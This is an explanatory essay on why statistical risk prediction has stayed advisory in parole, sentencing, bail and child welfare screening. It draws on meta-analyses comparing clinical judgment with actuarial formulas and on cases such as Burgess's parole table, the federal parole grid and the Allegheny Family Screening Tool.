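# Why better statistical prediction has not replaced human discretion in public decisions

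## What the comparisons of judgment and statistical prediction found

Many public decisions rest partly on a forecast of what somebody will do. A parole board considers whether a prisoner would break the law if released, a judge setting bail considers whether a defendant would return for trial, and a child welfare agency considers whether a child is likely to be harmed at home. Officials can make such forecasts by clinical judgment, in which a person weighs the information in their head, or by actuarial prediction (also called statistical or mechanical prediction), in which a fixed formula or table derived from past cases does the weighing. "Clinical judgment" comes from medicine and psychology, but the term also covers the judgment of judges and social workers. Researchers have compared the two methods since the 1920s, and in the great majority of comparisons the formulas have predicted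 at least as well as people. Parole boards, courts and child welfare agencies have nonetheless mostly left the decision to a person and treated the formula as advice. Scholars disagree about why, and the answer bears on what officials would do with AI systems that predict better than they can.

The comparison concerns how facts are combined, not how they are collected. People often supply a formula's inputs by interviewing, examining and rating. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) describes a 1941 study by Wittman that separates the two steps unusually well. Wittman built a 30-item scale to forecast how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy, setting the weights by hand from earlier studies. Some items were close to plain fact, such as how long the psychosis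 had lasted. Others, such as whether the patient had an "anal-erotic" character, were the kind of impression psychiatrists of the time relied on. The hospital's psychiatrists made their own forecasts at a conference before treatment began. Over all 343 patients, the scale picked the right one of five outcome categories about 81% of the time and the psychiatrists about 45%, even though the hospital's own therapy staff judged the outcomes, which probably favored the psychiatrists. The scale's information was no better than the psychiatrists', but the scale combined it differently.

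### Burgess's parole table

The earliest comparison known to Grove and Meehl concerned parole. In 1928 Ernest Burgess, a sociologist at the University of Chicago, published a study of 3,000 men paroled from three Illinois prisons. His method resembled that of life insurers, who use past death rates at each age to predict future ones. *Protecting the Public by Parole and by Parole Prediction* (Burgess, 1936) later explained the steps to prison officials. The researcher picks factors recorded in prison files, checks a large number of past cases to see which factors are associated with parole violation, adds those up for each man, and records how often men with each total violated parole.

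Burgess used 21 factors, including the type of offence, the man's age and his previous record. According to Schuessler's *Parole Prediction* (1955), a man earned one point for each factor on which he belonged to a class that violated parole less often than parolees in general. For example, if married men violated parole less often than average, a married man got a point and a single man got none. (Grove and Meehl say that expert opinion, rather than the observed rates, determined which classes counted as favourable.) All factors had equal weight. The following table shows the results for 1,000 of the men.

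| Favourable factors | Men | Violated parole |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 16–21 | 68 | 1.5% |
| 14–15 | 140 | 2.2% |
| 13 | 91 | 8.8% |
| 12 | 106 | 15.1% |
| 11 | 110 | 22.7% |
| 10 | 88 | 34.1% |
| 7–9 | 287 | 43.9% |
| 5–6 | 85 | 67.1% |
| 2–4 | 25 | 76.0% |

To use the table, a clerk counts a new candidate's favourable factors and looks up how often past parolees with the same score violated parole. Among men with 12 points, about 15 in 100 did. Little in the table would have surprised a warden, and Burgess himself remarked that the statistics bore out common sense in almost every case.

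Three prison psychiatrists also gave forecasts. They did slightly better than the tally at predicting who would succeed and much worse at predicting who would fail. They left a sizeable share of the men undecided, while the tally produced an answer for everyone. The psychiatrists had access to all 21 factors, but nobody knows how many they considered.

How much such a table adds depends on the base rate, the share of all people in a group to whom the predicted outcome happens. Of the 1,000 men in the table, 285 violated, a base rate of 28.5%. A board that predicted success for every man would therefore have been wrong 285 times. If it had instead used the table to predict failure for the groups in which more than half failed, those with six points or fewer, it would have picked out 110 men, of whom 76 violated and 34 did not. Those 34 mistakes and the 209 violators it missed add up to 243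 errors, about 15% fewer than before. Schuessler reports that the sociologists Ohlin and Duncan made this kind of calculation for 22 published tables and found an average reduction of 16%. The gain is small because so many men scored near the middle. The largest group, with seven to nine points, failed 44% of the time, so no forecast about a man in that group can be much better than a coin toss.

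The rarer an outcome is, the harder it is to beat the base rate on the number of correct predictions. If 10 of 100 people will be rearrested and a tool flags 20 people, including 7 of those 10, it makes 84 correct predictions, counting the 77 people it didn't flag who are not rearrested. Predicting that nobody will be rearrested is correct 90 times. Yet the tool still identifies a higher-risk group, since 35% of the people it flagged are rearrested, compared with fewer than 4% of the rest.

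Researchers therefore often report a different measure, the AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the chance that a tool ranks a random person who had the outcome above a random person who did not. Suppose two people were rearrested, with risk scores of 8 and 5, and three were not, with scores of 6, 3 and 2. The 8 is higher than all three of the other group's scores and the 5 is higher than two of them, so the tool orders five of the six possible pairs correctly and its AUC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The same count for Burgess's table, with ties counted as half, gives about 0.79. That figure is inflated because it tests the table on the same men whose outcomes were used to calculate its rates. An AUC does not depend directly on the base rate, which makes it useful for comparing tools. For the same reason, an official cannot learn from it what share of the people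 above a cut-off will go on to offend.

### The reviews since 1954

Paul Meehl's 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* reviewed the roughly 20 studies that had compared clinicians' predictions with a formula's. In every one, the formula was at least as accurate as the clinicians. (Meehl had scored one study for the clinicians, but its statistics turned out to be inflated and it should have counted as a tie.) In several studies, the clinicians had the formula's data and much more. Sarbin's 1943 study of first-year college grades is typical. His equation used an aptitude test and the high school record. The counsellors had both, plus further tests, a personality inventory, an eight-page form about the student's life and an interview. The two methods were about equally accurate for women, and for men the equation explained 8% more of the variation in grades.

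Meehl's book alarmed clinicians and prompted a series of new comparisons. The largest later synthesis, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), was a meta-analysis that pooled the results of 136 studies of health and human behaviour, on subjects ranging from diagnosis and job training to parole violation and bankruptcy. On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate than the clinicians. Depending on the analysis, the formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies and the clinicians in 6% to 16%.

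The 10% average advantage is a difference of 0.1 on a common scale, which the team used because the studies reported accuracy in different units. Grove and Meehl explain that a difference of 0.1 corresponds to a clinician who gets 50 cases in 100 right and a formula that gets 60. So for a hard prediction, where the clinician is right about half the time, the formula gets about ten more cases in every 100 right on average. The advantage shrinks as the task gets easier, because the conversion stretches the scale towards its ends. By the same arithmetic, a difference of 0.1 means about seven more correct cases in 100 when the clinician already gets 80 right, and about five more when the clinician gets 90.

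Grove and Meehl also used 0.1 as the line for a decisive result. By that rule, 64 studies favoured the formula, 64 were roughly level and 8 favoured the clinician. In most of the 136 studies the clinicians had everything the formula had and more, and the formula never had extra information. A tie under those conditions means that neither the extra information nor the clinician's skill in reading it improved accuracy. The eight studies that favoured the clinician shared no field, profession or other obvious feature, which disappointed the researchers, who had hoped to find areas where clinicians excel. Experience and years of training made little or no difference. Clinicians did relatively worse when the evidence included an interview, which is awkward for institutions, such as parole boards, that build their procedure around a hearing.

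In *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project*, a second team (Ægisdóttir, White and colleagues, 2006) searched 56 years of mental health research and found 67 studies. Statistical methods were again somewhat more accurate overall, and in the most stringent set of studies the gain was 13%. The gain varied with the kind of prediction, the type of formula and the amount of information available, so neither 10% nor 13% necessarily applies to a particular agency.

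Hiring and university admission are closer to official decisions than therapy is, because someone must choose among applicants. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) pooled 25 samples from 17 studies in which experts and formulas worked from closely matched information. The experts knew the jobs and organizations in question. The paper measured accuracy as the correlation between predictions and later outcomes, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Formulas reached 0.44 for job performance, compared with 0.28 for experts, and 0.58 for grades, compared with 0.48. The gap was smaller for promotion at work (0.42 against 0.36), and there was almost none for academic outcomes other than grades (0.47 against 0.46).

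The hiring result is the strongest in this literature, but it rests on small studies. When Kuncel and colleagues applied their strictest correction for overfitting, the formulas' advantage disappeared on two of the outcomes, though it never reversed. In one of their samples, faculty ratings of 38 students predicted later achievement clearly better than the formula did, with a correlation of 0.74 compared with 0.54.

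Later comparisons in medicine have had more mixed results. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) attributed the differences between doctors and diagnostic rules mainly to where each drew the line between sick and well. A rule that calls more people sick will miss fewer illnesses but raise more false alarms, and whether that is an improvement depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. A formula and a parole board may also differ in the risk they tolerate, as well as in how well they rank people, so any claim that the formula "beats" the board calls for the same caution.

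### Why formulas do better

Kuncel and colleagues draw a general lesson from the earlier reviews: people are good at collecting information and less good at combining it. They explain the weakness with the lens model of the psychologist Egon Brunswik, which divides a judge's accuracy into parts. ("Judge" here means anyone who makes forecasts.) Suppose a judge has forecast outcomes for many people from the same set of facts, or cues. One regression fits the actual outcomes to the cues and yields the best weighted sum; its correlation with the outcomes is *Rₑ*. Another regression fits the judge's own forecasts to the cues and yields a model of the judge, a set of weights that describes how this person usually reasons. The correlation between the judge's forecasts and that model is *Rₛ*, a measure of consistency. *G* is the correlation between the two models' predictions, and shows how close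 the judge's usual weights come to the right ones. *C* is the correlation between what the two regressions leave unexplained, so it captures anything valid that the judge sees and a weighted sum does not. The judge's accuracy *r* is then:

*r = G · Rₑ · Rₛ + C · √(1 − Rₑ²) · √(1 − Rₛ²)*

If *C* is zero, the judge's accuracy is *G · Rₑ · Rₛ*. The model of the judge applies the judge's weights consistently, so its accuracy is *G · Rₑ*. If *Rₑ* is 0.6, *G* is 0.9 and *Rₛ* is 0.7, the judge's accuracy is 0.38, the model's is 0.54 and the best formula's is 0.60. In this example, the gap between the judge and the best formula comes mostly from inconsistency and much less from mistaken weights.

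Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, worked out when a model of a judge should predict better than the judge, and tested this on clinicians who used a personality questionnaire to tell psychosis from neurosis. The models generally predicted better. Later work has found the same pattern so regularly that Kuncel and colleagues call it one of the most striking results in the field. When people depart from their usual habits of judgment, they feel they have an insight into the case, and sometimes they do. Goldberg's clinicians showed a little valid knowledge that the weighted sums missed. In the example above, though, *C* would have to reach about 0.28 for the judge to match the model, and studies typically find it at zero or very small. These averages don't rule out what Meehl called a broken-leg cue, a rare and decisive fact that the formula does not include.

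The exact weights in a formula matter less than one might expect. In a 1931 study of 1,192 Minnesota cases, Vold scored parolees with and without weights and found that the two rankings correlated at 0.92. Ohlin later showed that 12 of the Illinois factors predicted as well as Burgess's 21. In *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (1972), Dawes argued that even linear models with random weights outperform real judges, provided that each cue points in the right direction. His later and better-known paper, *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making*, extended the case to weights chosen by intuition. Careful weighting still helps somewhat. Grove and Meehl found that fitted weights gave the best results and that plain sums of raw scores did less well. But much of a formula's advantage comes from treating like cases alike. It gives the same answer in the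 afternoon as in the morning, and an unusually vivid interview does not change the weight it gives to the criminal record.

Analysts can also use outcomes to correct a formula in a way that people rarely use them to correct their own judgment. The officials who set bail or grant parole get feedback that is late, incomplete and one-sided. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, points out that a judge may learn that releasing a defendant was a mistake but never finds out whether a detained defendant would have come to trial. A formula has the same limitation if its past cases include only people who went free. Within those cases, however, an analyst can compare every forecast with what happened.

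Someone has to check statistical tables and keep them up to date. Hakeem compared 1,108 Illinois parolees from 1939 and 1940 with the state's 1938 table and found that they violated parole less often than it predicted at every score level, by about 13% on average. Ohlin confirmed the drift in 8,013 men. Without correction, the table would have kept overpredicting violations, but Ohlin found a way to update it every year. Violations in the first year of parole bore a steady relation to violations over the full five years, so an analyst didn't have to wait five years to revise the table.

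### How a score can enter a decision

A risk score is the number or category that an actuarial tool gives a person, such as low, moderate or high risk of rearrest. An accurate score changes nothing until an official does something with it, and agencies can give it very different amounts of force. McKay reports a four-part scale by the economist Alex Albright, which runs from no algorithmic information to rules that dictate the outcome. For public agencies it helps to add one more step, the default, just short of the top:

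1. Not used. The official decides without a score.
2. Shown. The official sees the score and makes of it what they like.
3. Recommended. The score comes with advice, such as "release without money bail", which the official may ignore.
4. Default unless overridden. The indicated outcome takes effect unless the official steps in, perhaps with written reasons.
5. Binding. The score settles the outcome and the official has no say.

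Officials keep discretion, the legal power to choose among outcomes in a particular case, at every step except the last. An override is a decision that departs from the score or its recommendation. Officials can override easily at the second and third steps, but less easily at the fourth.

Kentucky's bail system shows that a risk score and a recommendation based on it can have different effects in practice. The state's 2011 form, which descended from Burgess's tally, asked twelve yes-or-no questions and assigned points for unfavourable answers: seven for a new charge while another case was pending, two for a past failure to appear, one for a prior felony conviction. Totals of 0 to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. Judges saw the category but not the number. In the spring of 2011 the form put 90% of cases in the low or moderate groups, but judges released only 32% of those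 defendants without money bail. That June the legislature passed a law that recommended release without money bail for both groups and left the scoring unchanged. Albright compared defendants on either side of the line between 13 and 14 points. Lenient decisions rose by 50% just below the line, where the new recommendation applied, and did not change just above it.

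## How parole and sentencing took up risk scores

### The Illinois actuaries

Illinois began giving its parole board risk scores after a corruption scandal. In 1926 escaping inmates killed a deputy warden, and police searching his office found letters about a scheme in which he and other officials sold paroles for cash and political favours. The governor appointed a commission of independent experts, whose history Stevenson and Cox (2026) trace in *Eugenic Criminology and the Birth of Predictive Algorithms in Criminal Justice*. Burgess sat on the commission, and his parole study formed part of its report. A published table must have appealed to a board that the public suspected of taking bribes. *Underpinning Parole in Illinois*, an editorial in a criminology journal, blamed parole's troubles mainly on poor selection of parolees and announced that the state would adopt Burgess's plan at once.

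The state began to use the method in 1933 and hired a "sociologist-actuary" for each of its three adult prisons. Ferris Laune, the first of these actuaries, wrote in *A Technique for Developing Criteria of Parolability* that their job was to score all the male prisoners who came before the parole board. He suspected that the files left out what prisoners knew about each other. With the help of Nathan Leopold, who was serving life for murder, he collected inmates' hunches about how 150 fellow prisoners would do on parole. Years later, Ohlin and Lawrence compared the hunches with how 110 of the men had done. Schuessler reports that the hunches did slightly worse than Burgess's method, and that neither did much better than the base rate.

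Nearly all of Burgess's 21 factors were fixed by the time a man was sentenced. Only his punishment record in prison could show reform, so the board could learn very little from the score about whether he had changed there. The factors included race or nationality and "social types" such as hobo and ne'er-do-well. Clark Tibbitts, who succeeded Laune, built a version in which being Black counted as a "black mark".

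On the scale from unused to binding, the Illinois scores were only "shown" to the board. Burgess, who invented the method, did not ask for more. Ohlin, by then the state's research sociologist, wrote a manual for other states, the Russell Sage Foundation's *Selection for Parole* (1951). In its introduction, Burgess and the criminologist Thorsten Sellin wrote that statistical prediction deals with groups of cases and that boards should combine it with close study of each prisoner. They also endorsed a 1939 national parole conference's principle that boards should have "broad discretion" over the time and conditions of release. Sheldon and Eleanor Glueck, who built a rival instrument at Harvard, proposed a much bolder plan, which was never adopted. A tribunal of psychiatrists and other experts would take over sentencing from judges, use scores to identify dangerous people, and hold them for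 life if necessary.

Illinois was the only state to use a parole prediction instrument until the 1960s, according to Stevenson and Cox, who cite the legal scholar Bernard Harcourt. An early trial on federal prisoners had discouraging results. In the table Barkev Sanders made from 5,683 men released in the year to June 1934, violation rates rose steadily as scores worsened, but the pattern became erratic when he scored 2,838 men released in the next six months. Schuessler attributed the slow spread of prediction tables to political, legal, economic and ideological circumstances, but he also thought they had not greatly reduced uncertainty about how a parolee would behave. California developed its own scores, called base expectancies, around 1960. Illinois replaced parole with mandatory supervised release in 1978, according to the Illinois Criminal Justice Information Authority's *Parole and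 Mandatory Supervised Release in Illinois*, so new sentences no longer involved a release decision that scores could inform.

### The federal parole grid

The federal government went much further than Illinois. Since 1930 the US Board of Parole had decided whether to parole federal prisoners, with wide discretion and few explanations. In the early 1970s researchers led by Don Gottfredson and Leslie Wilkins studied the Board's past decisions and found that they depended largely on how serious the crime was and how likely the prisoner seemed to reoffend. The Board tried out guidelines in 1972 that suggested prison terms based on what it had usually required in similar cases, and it soon applied them nationally.

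The risk half of the guidelines was the Salient Factor Score. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *A Comparison of the Federal Sentencing Guidelines Criminal History Category* explains that researchers built it from federal prisoners released in 1970 and checked it on two further samples from the same year before the Board adopted it. The first version had nine items, including schooling and employment, but later revisions cut most of the items that did not concern criminal history. The 1981 version gave a prisoner up to ten points, with more points meaning lower risk:

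- up to three for having few or no earlier convictions;
- up to two for having few or no earlier terms in custody of more than 30 days;
- up to two for age at the time of the offence, with the full two at 26 or over;
- one for having spent at least three years out of custody before the offence;
- one for not having been on probation, on parole or an escapee at the time;
- one for having no history of heroin or opiate dependence.

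For example, a man of 24 commits a robbery while on parole. He has two earlier convictions (one point) and one earlier prison term (one point). He gets one point for his age and one for never having depended on opiates. He gets no points for time out of custody, because his prison term ended the year before, and none for his status at the time, because he was on parole. His total is four, which the guidelines call a "fair" prognosis.

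A hearing examiner then rated the severity of the offence. The guidelines listed examples for each category, and the examiner categorised unlisted offences by comparing them with these examples. Severity determined the row of a grid and the score determined the column. The corresponding cell gave the customary time in prison before release. The table shows three of the eight rows in the later version of the grid, with times in months.

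| Offence severity | Very good (8–10 points) | Good (6–7) | Fair (4–5) | Poor (0–3) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Category three | up to 10 | 12–16 | 18–24 | 24–32 |
| Category five, such as robbery | 24–36 | 36–48 | 48–60 | 60–72 |
| Category seven | 52–80 | 64–92 | 78–110 | 100–148 |

The robber in the example would serve four to five years, about twice as long as a robber with a very good score. But the offence affected the time served more than the forecast did. For a man with a fair score, moving from offence category three to category seven more than quadrupled the time.

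The ranges assumed good conduct in prison. Misconduct could delay release, and outstanding progress in a prison programme could bring it forward. The Board could also go outside the range if it gave its reasons. A 1976 statute, which renamed the Board the US Parole Commission, required good cause and a specific written explanation for doing so. That puts the federal guidelines at "default unless overridden", two steps above Illinois. In practice the default strongly influenced release dates. In 1981 the *Criminal Law Newsletter* described the grid as a system that "fixes release dates", and reported that many critics thought the Commission was in effect sentencing prisoners a second time.

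### The sentencing guidelines of 1987

Congress abolished parole for new federal crimes in the Sentencing Reform Act of 1984, which also created the Sentencing Commission to write guidelines for judges. The new rules applied to crimes committed from November 1987. The guidelines used a grid similar to the one for parole, with 43 offence levels down the side, six criminal history categories across the top and a range of months in each cell. Judges had to stay within the range unless a case had some feature that the Commission had not adequately considered, so the guidelines, like the parole grid, were a default that officials could override. They remained mandatory until the Supreme Court made them advisory in *United States v. Booker* (2005).

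Prediction played a secondary role in the sentencing guidelines. The offence level depended on the harm done, such as the amount of money stolen or the weight of drugs sold. The Commission started from average past sentences, then adjusted them to reflect policy and new statutes. Criminal history does predict reoffending, but the Commission also counted it because it regarded repeat offenders as more blameworthy. A tool designed mainly to predict reoffending would almost certainly have included age, since young adults reoffend more than older ones, and the Salient Factor Score gave points for it. Yet for many years the Commission instructed judges that age was not ordinarily relevant to a decision to depart from the guideline range.

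So Congress was willing to take discretion away from judges, on a larger scale than anyone had tried with a parole table. It did so mainly to make sentences more uniform and certain, and better forecasting was at most a secondary aim. A general attachment to official discretion therefore cannot fully explain why scores have stayed advisory.

The Salient Factor Score remained in use after federal parole ended. The Commission took over parole decisions for prisoners sentenced under the District of Columbia's code, and the U.S. Parole Commission (2002) confirmed that it used the score for them too. In February 2026, the Commission's rules still directed it to apply numerical guidelines that include the score, while allowing decisions outside them "where warranted".

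### The later tools

Four instruments have dominated the argument about scores since the 1990s. They differ in what they ask and in who sees the answer.

| Tool | What goes in | What comes out | Who sees it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Level of Service Inventory–Revised (LSI-R) | 54 items from an interview and the file, covering criminal record, work, money, family, friends, drink and drugs, attitudes and more | A total from 0 to 54 | Probation and prison staff, some parole boards, and judges where the pre-sentence report includes it |
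| COMPAS | A questionnaire of more than 100 questions, part from the file and part from the defendant | Separate scores from 1 to 10 for risks such as reoffending and violence | Probation and prison staff, and judges in some states |
| Public Safety Assessment (PSA) | Nine facts about age, current charge, convictions, jail or prison sentences and missed court dates, with no interview | Scores from 1 to 6 for missing court and for a new arrest, plus a flag for violence | Judges and lawyers at the first bail hearings |
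| Virginia's nonviolent offender instrument | A worksheet on the offence, criminal record, age, sex, employment and marital status | A points total, and whether it falls below a cut-off | The sentencing judge, with the guideline papers |

Canadian psychologists designed the LSI-R for a new purpose, helping probation officers decide what to work on. It therefore asks about things that can change, such as a person's job and friends, whereas the Salient Factor Score, which the CSG Justice Center (2013) classes as a second-generation tool, relies mainly on facts that cannot. Courts nevertheless began to use tools like the LSI-R in sentencing. *Punishing Risk* (2018), a law review article, calls this an "off-label" use because the tools' creators had warned that they were not meant to help decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. The American Law Institute, an influential body of lawyers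 that drafts model laws, still endorsed using them in sentencing.

Virginia's instrument is an exception to that criticism, because the state commissioned it for sentencing. When Virginia abolished parole in the mid-1990s, the legislature expected violent offenders to serve longer terms and wanted to save prison space by diverting others. It asked the state's sentencing commission to find the lowest-risk quarter of the drug and property offenders whom the guidelines would otherwise send to prison. The commission tested a worksheet and extended it statewide in 2002. A defendant who scores below the cut-off gets a recommendation for an alternative such as probation or a short jail term, while anyone who scores higher keeps the ordinary guideline recommendation. The judge may ignore the advice in either case, so the instrument counts as "recommended".

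Local policy determines whether the PSA counts as "shown" or "recommended". Many jurisdictions add a local chart that turns the scores into advice about release conditions, and two counties can attach different advice to the same score. Kentucky, which had scored defendants since 1976 according to McKay, replaced its twelve-question form with the PSA in 2013. The foundation now called Arnold Ventures paid for the PSA's development and published its factors and weights. COMPAS is much less open, because its owner, Equivant (formerly Northpointe), has published little about how it calculates the scores.

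*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of the research on courts, finds that most of these tools use old-fashioned statistics, although press coverage often calls them artificial intelligence. The PSA's weights seem to come from a standard regression, rounded to whole numbers so that staff can add them up. Researchers who tried to reconstruct COMPAS concluded that it behaves much like a weighted sum. The review found only one deployed instrument that used more advanced machine learning, a tool at Pennsylvania's parole board that combines the predictions of many decision trees. Almost all the public evidence on how officials treat risk scores therefore comes from tools descended from Burgess's table.

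### The opposition of 2020

For most of the 2010s, people who wanted to reduce American jail populations supported pretrial scores. Money bail keeps people in jail because they are poor, and scores seemed to offer a fairer way to decide who should be released. The Pretrial Justice Institute, a reform organization, promoted the tools for years on those grounds. But in 2018 more than 100 civil rights and community groups signed a statement against them, and in 2019 a group of 27 researchers warned that they had serious technical flaws. In February 2020 the institute reversed its position, saying the tools could have no place in a fair pretrial system. Its main reason was that they were built on arrest and court records, which reflect unequal policing, and so reproduced that inequality.

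The institute's complaint was about fairness, and unlike the clinicians who objected to Meehl, it did not claim that people predict better than a formula. A tool can accurately predict future arrests and still be unfair if police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct. But a judge who reads the same criminal record has the same problem, and would still have that record without the score.

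That November, about 56% of California voters rejected a 2018 state law that would have abolished money bail and sorted defendants by risk instead. Pretrial staff would have released most low-risk defendants before they saw a judge, which would have made the score close to a default for that group. The bail industry had collected enough signatures to force the referendum, Proposition 25. It is hard to tell from the result what voters thought of risk scores, because a vote against the law was also a vote to keep money bail. Bail companies campaigned against the law to save their business, while Human Rights Watch and the state's NAACP opposed it partly because they distrusted the tools.

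The opposition damaged the tools' reputation among reformers more than it reduced their use. Kentucky and New Jersey, which had both adopted the PSA statewide, kept it. Some reform bodies still wanted more scoring in parole. The Council on Criminal Justice's *Recommendation 10* urges legislatures to require parole boards to use a validated instrument for people serving long sentences and to consider the results in their decisions.

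### How many boards and courts use scores

*Parole in Perspective* (Wang 2025), the best recent count for parole, examined the 35 states that still have discretionary parole for many or most prison sentences and found that most of their boards consult a risk tool at some point. It was published by the Prison Policy Initiative, an advocacy group that favours more release. Wang gives no exact total, but her preliminary list names eleven states. They include Alabama, Missouri and Nebraska, which use a system developed in Ohio, and Colorado and Connecticut, which have their own. Several more states mention risk assessments on their boards' websites.

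"Most" is probably right, but it covers a variety of practices. Some states' guidelines are a single worksheet that produces one score, while in other states the statute only mentions a risk assessment. Older surveys also grouped different practices together. In the National Institute of Corrections' *Use of Risk Assessments for Parole Release Consideration* (2001), Delaware and Massachusetts reported instruments that nobody had validated. *The Future of Parole in America* (2017) found that a majority of boards had adopted guidelines, decision instruments or risk tools, but it did not count the three separately.

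Parole boards generally treat the score as advice. California's panels consider it along with all other relevant information, according to Wang's *Release standards and guidelines for discretionary parole systems, 2025* (Prison Policy Initiative, 2025). Wang describes departures from this advice as expected and even common, and the ones she reports mostly keep people in prison. In every month of the 2023 or 2024 data she shows for Alabama and West Virginia, boards granted parole far less often than their guidelines recommended. A few states give the score more force. Hawaii's board must release a prisoner whom the assessment rates as low risk unless certain exceptions apply or the board can show good cause to refuse. Louisiana went further with a 2024 law under which a score alone can make some prisoners ineligible for parole.

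In her 2014 paper *Evidence-Based Sentencing and the Scientific Rationalization of Discrimination*, the legal scholar Sonja Starr wrote that courts in at least twenty states were using risk scores for sentencing in some form. That number doesn't measure how often judges in those states see a score, and the practice may have spread or shrunk since. The role of the scores is clearer. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, whose review runs from bail to parole and draws mainly on the United States, describe a human adjudicator as making the final decision with or without a tool.

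## How child welfare agencies took up risk scores

Child welfare agencies mostly use risk scores at the start of a case. Someone, often a teacher, doctor or police officer, calls a hotline to report that a child may be suffering abuse or neglect. The agency then has to decide, often within hours, whether to "screen in" the report and send an investigator or "screen it out". The United States has four million such calls a year, according to *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025), and agencies investigate roughly half of them. An investigation can frighten a family that has done nothing wrong, but screening out the wrong call can leave a child in danger. Grimon and Mills calculate that most children in California with a first confirmed finding of maltreatment had been the subject of an earlier report that nobody investigated.

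### Checklists

Child welfare agencies used paper forms to assess risk before they had algorithms. A consensus-based checklist contains factors that experts agree are important, such as a parent's drug use or the child's age. The worker rates each factor and then uses clinical judgment to assess the overall risk. An actuarial checklist may cover much the same factors, but it converts the answers into a risk score.

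In 2000 Christopher Baird and Dennis Wagner published the best-known comparison of consensus-based and actuarial risk instruments. They scored families from several jurisdictions on Washington's and California's consensus-based instruments and Michigan's actuarial one, then checked what happened to the families over the next 18 months. Michigan's instrument separated high-risk from low-risk families more accurately. Some caution is warranted because both men worked for the organization that had developed it, but the result agrees with the wider finding that people collect information better than they combine it. In Britain, Macdonald, Lewis and colleagues similarly wrote in *THE SAAF STUDY* (2014) that social workers were good at gathering information, but that research and reviews of serious cases had found weaknesses in their risk assessments.

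Many of the answers on such a form require a home visit, so the form is of limited use to someone deciding whether to make one. The newer tools instead calculate a score from records the government already holds. By 2021, 26 states had at least considered predictive analytics in child welfare, according to an American Civil Liberties Union survey that *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) cites.

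### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, began using the first automated tool of this kind in August 2016. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) is the fullest recent account. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan were on the team that built the tool.

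State law requires the county to investigate every report that meets the statutory definition of abuse, so the tool affects only the remaining reports. These are mostly of neglect and make up about 85% of the total in the data studied. Before 2016, the county expected call screeners to look up a family's history in a large government database, but gave them little guidance on how to weigh what they found and couldn't check whether they had looked. Screeners also never learned what became of the families, so they had little opportunity to improve.

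According to Allegheny County (2019), the tool uses hundreds of data elements about everyone named in the report, including earlier reports, court and jail records and the child's birth record. It does not use race. For each child in the home, the tool estimates the chance that a court will remove the child within two years if the agency investigates. It converts that chance to a score from 1 to 20, and the highest score in the household determines what the screener sees.

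| Highest score in the household | What the screener sees | Indicated outcome | Who may override it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 18–20, with a child aged 16 or under | A "high risk" notice without the number | Investigate | A supervisor, who must explicitly approve screening out |
| 10 or below, with no child under 12 | A "low risk" notice without the number | Screen out | The screener, without special approval |
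| Any other case | The number | None | Not applicable |

The county has changed the exact cut-offs over time. On the scale from unused to binding, the score is "shown" in ordinary cases, "recommended" when it is low and "default unless overridden" when it is high. A low score is easier to override than a high one. The low-risk notice at first covered only 4% of reports. Supervisors have the final say on every report. The investigators who visit the family don't see the score, so it should not directly influence their conclusions.

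Officials decide whether to remove a child, so a tool fitted to past removals partly reflects which families officials tend to break up. There is some evidence that the score also tracks harm itself. AUT's *Algorithm sensitive to child injury risk* (2020), a notice from the Auckland university where the tool's lead developer worked, reported that children with high scores were considerably more likely to be hospitalized for injury, abuse or self-harm.

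Allegheny County still uses the tool. In October 2026 the county's web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, described it in the present tense as an aid meant to "support, not replace" professional judgment. A federal inquiry into whether the tool discriminates against people with disabilities has been open since 2022. The inquiry had produced no public findings by July 2026, according to Project Milk Carton's *The Number That Knocks* (2026), an online series that strongly criticizes these tools.

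### The racial gap in Allegheny

Much of the argument about the Allegheny tool has concerned race. In 2022 Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues compared the county workers' decisions with a simulation in which the tool decided alone. The tool would have screened in 71% of Black children and 51% of white children, a gap of 20 percentage points. The workers, who could see the scores and depart from them, had a gap of 9 points.

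The county then told the researchers that their data contained errors, such as duplicate identities for some children, and sent them a new file. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) repeats every calculation using the new file. The table gives the corrected shares of children screened in.

| Who decided | Black children | White children | Gap (points) |
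| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Tool alone (simulated) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

The main finding held in the corrected data, but the finding that the tool alone was more accurate than the workers did not. With the correction, the tool's accuracy fell from 51.0% to 48.4%, and the workers' rose from 46.5% to 50.4%. The team concluded that it could no longer say which was better. These figures measure accuracy in predicting whether a child was later placed in foster care. The workers were not trying to predict that, and placement depends partly on whether anyone investigates.

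The estimate of the racial gap has weaknesses too. The simulated rule investigated every child whom the tool rated high-risk, 58% of the total, while the workers investigated about half of the Black children and fewer of the white ones. Some of the difference in the gaps may come from the simulation's cut-off, and a stricter one could have given a different answer. Rittenhouse and her co-authors object that the exercise is "purely theoretical", because the county never meant the tool to work without people. That objection is fair if the question is whether Allegheny should have adopted the tool as it did. But finding out what would happen if a score replaced the workers requires a comparison of this kind, and no agency has supplied one from actual practice.

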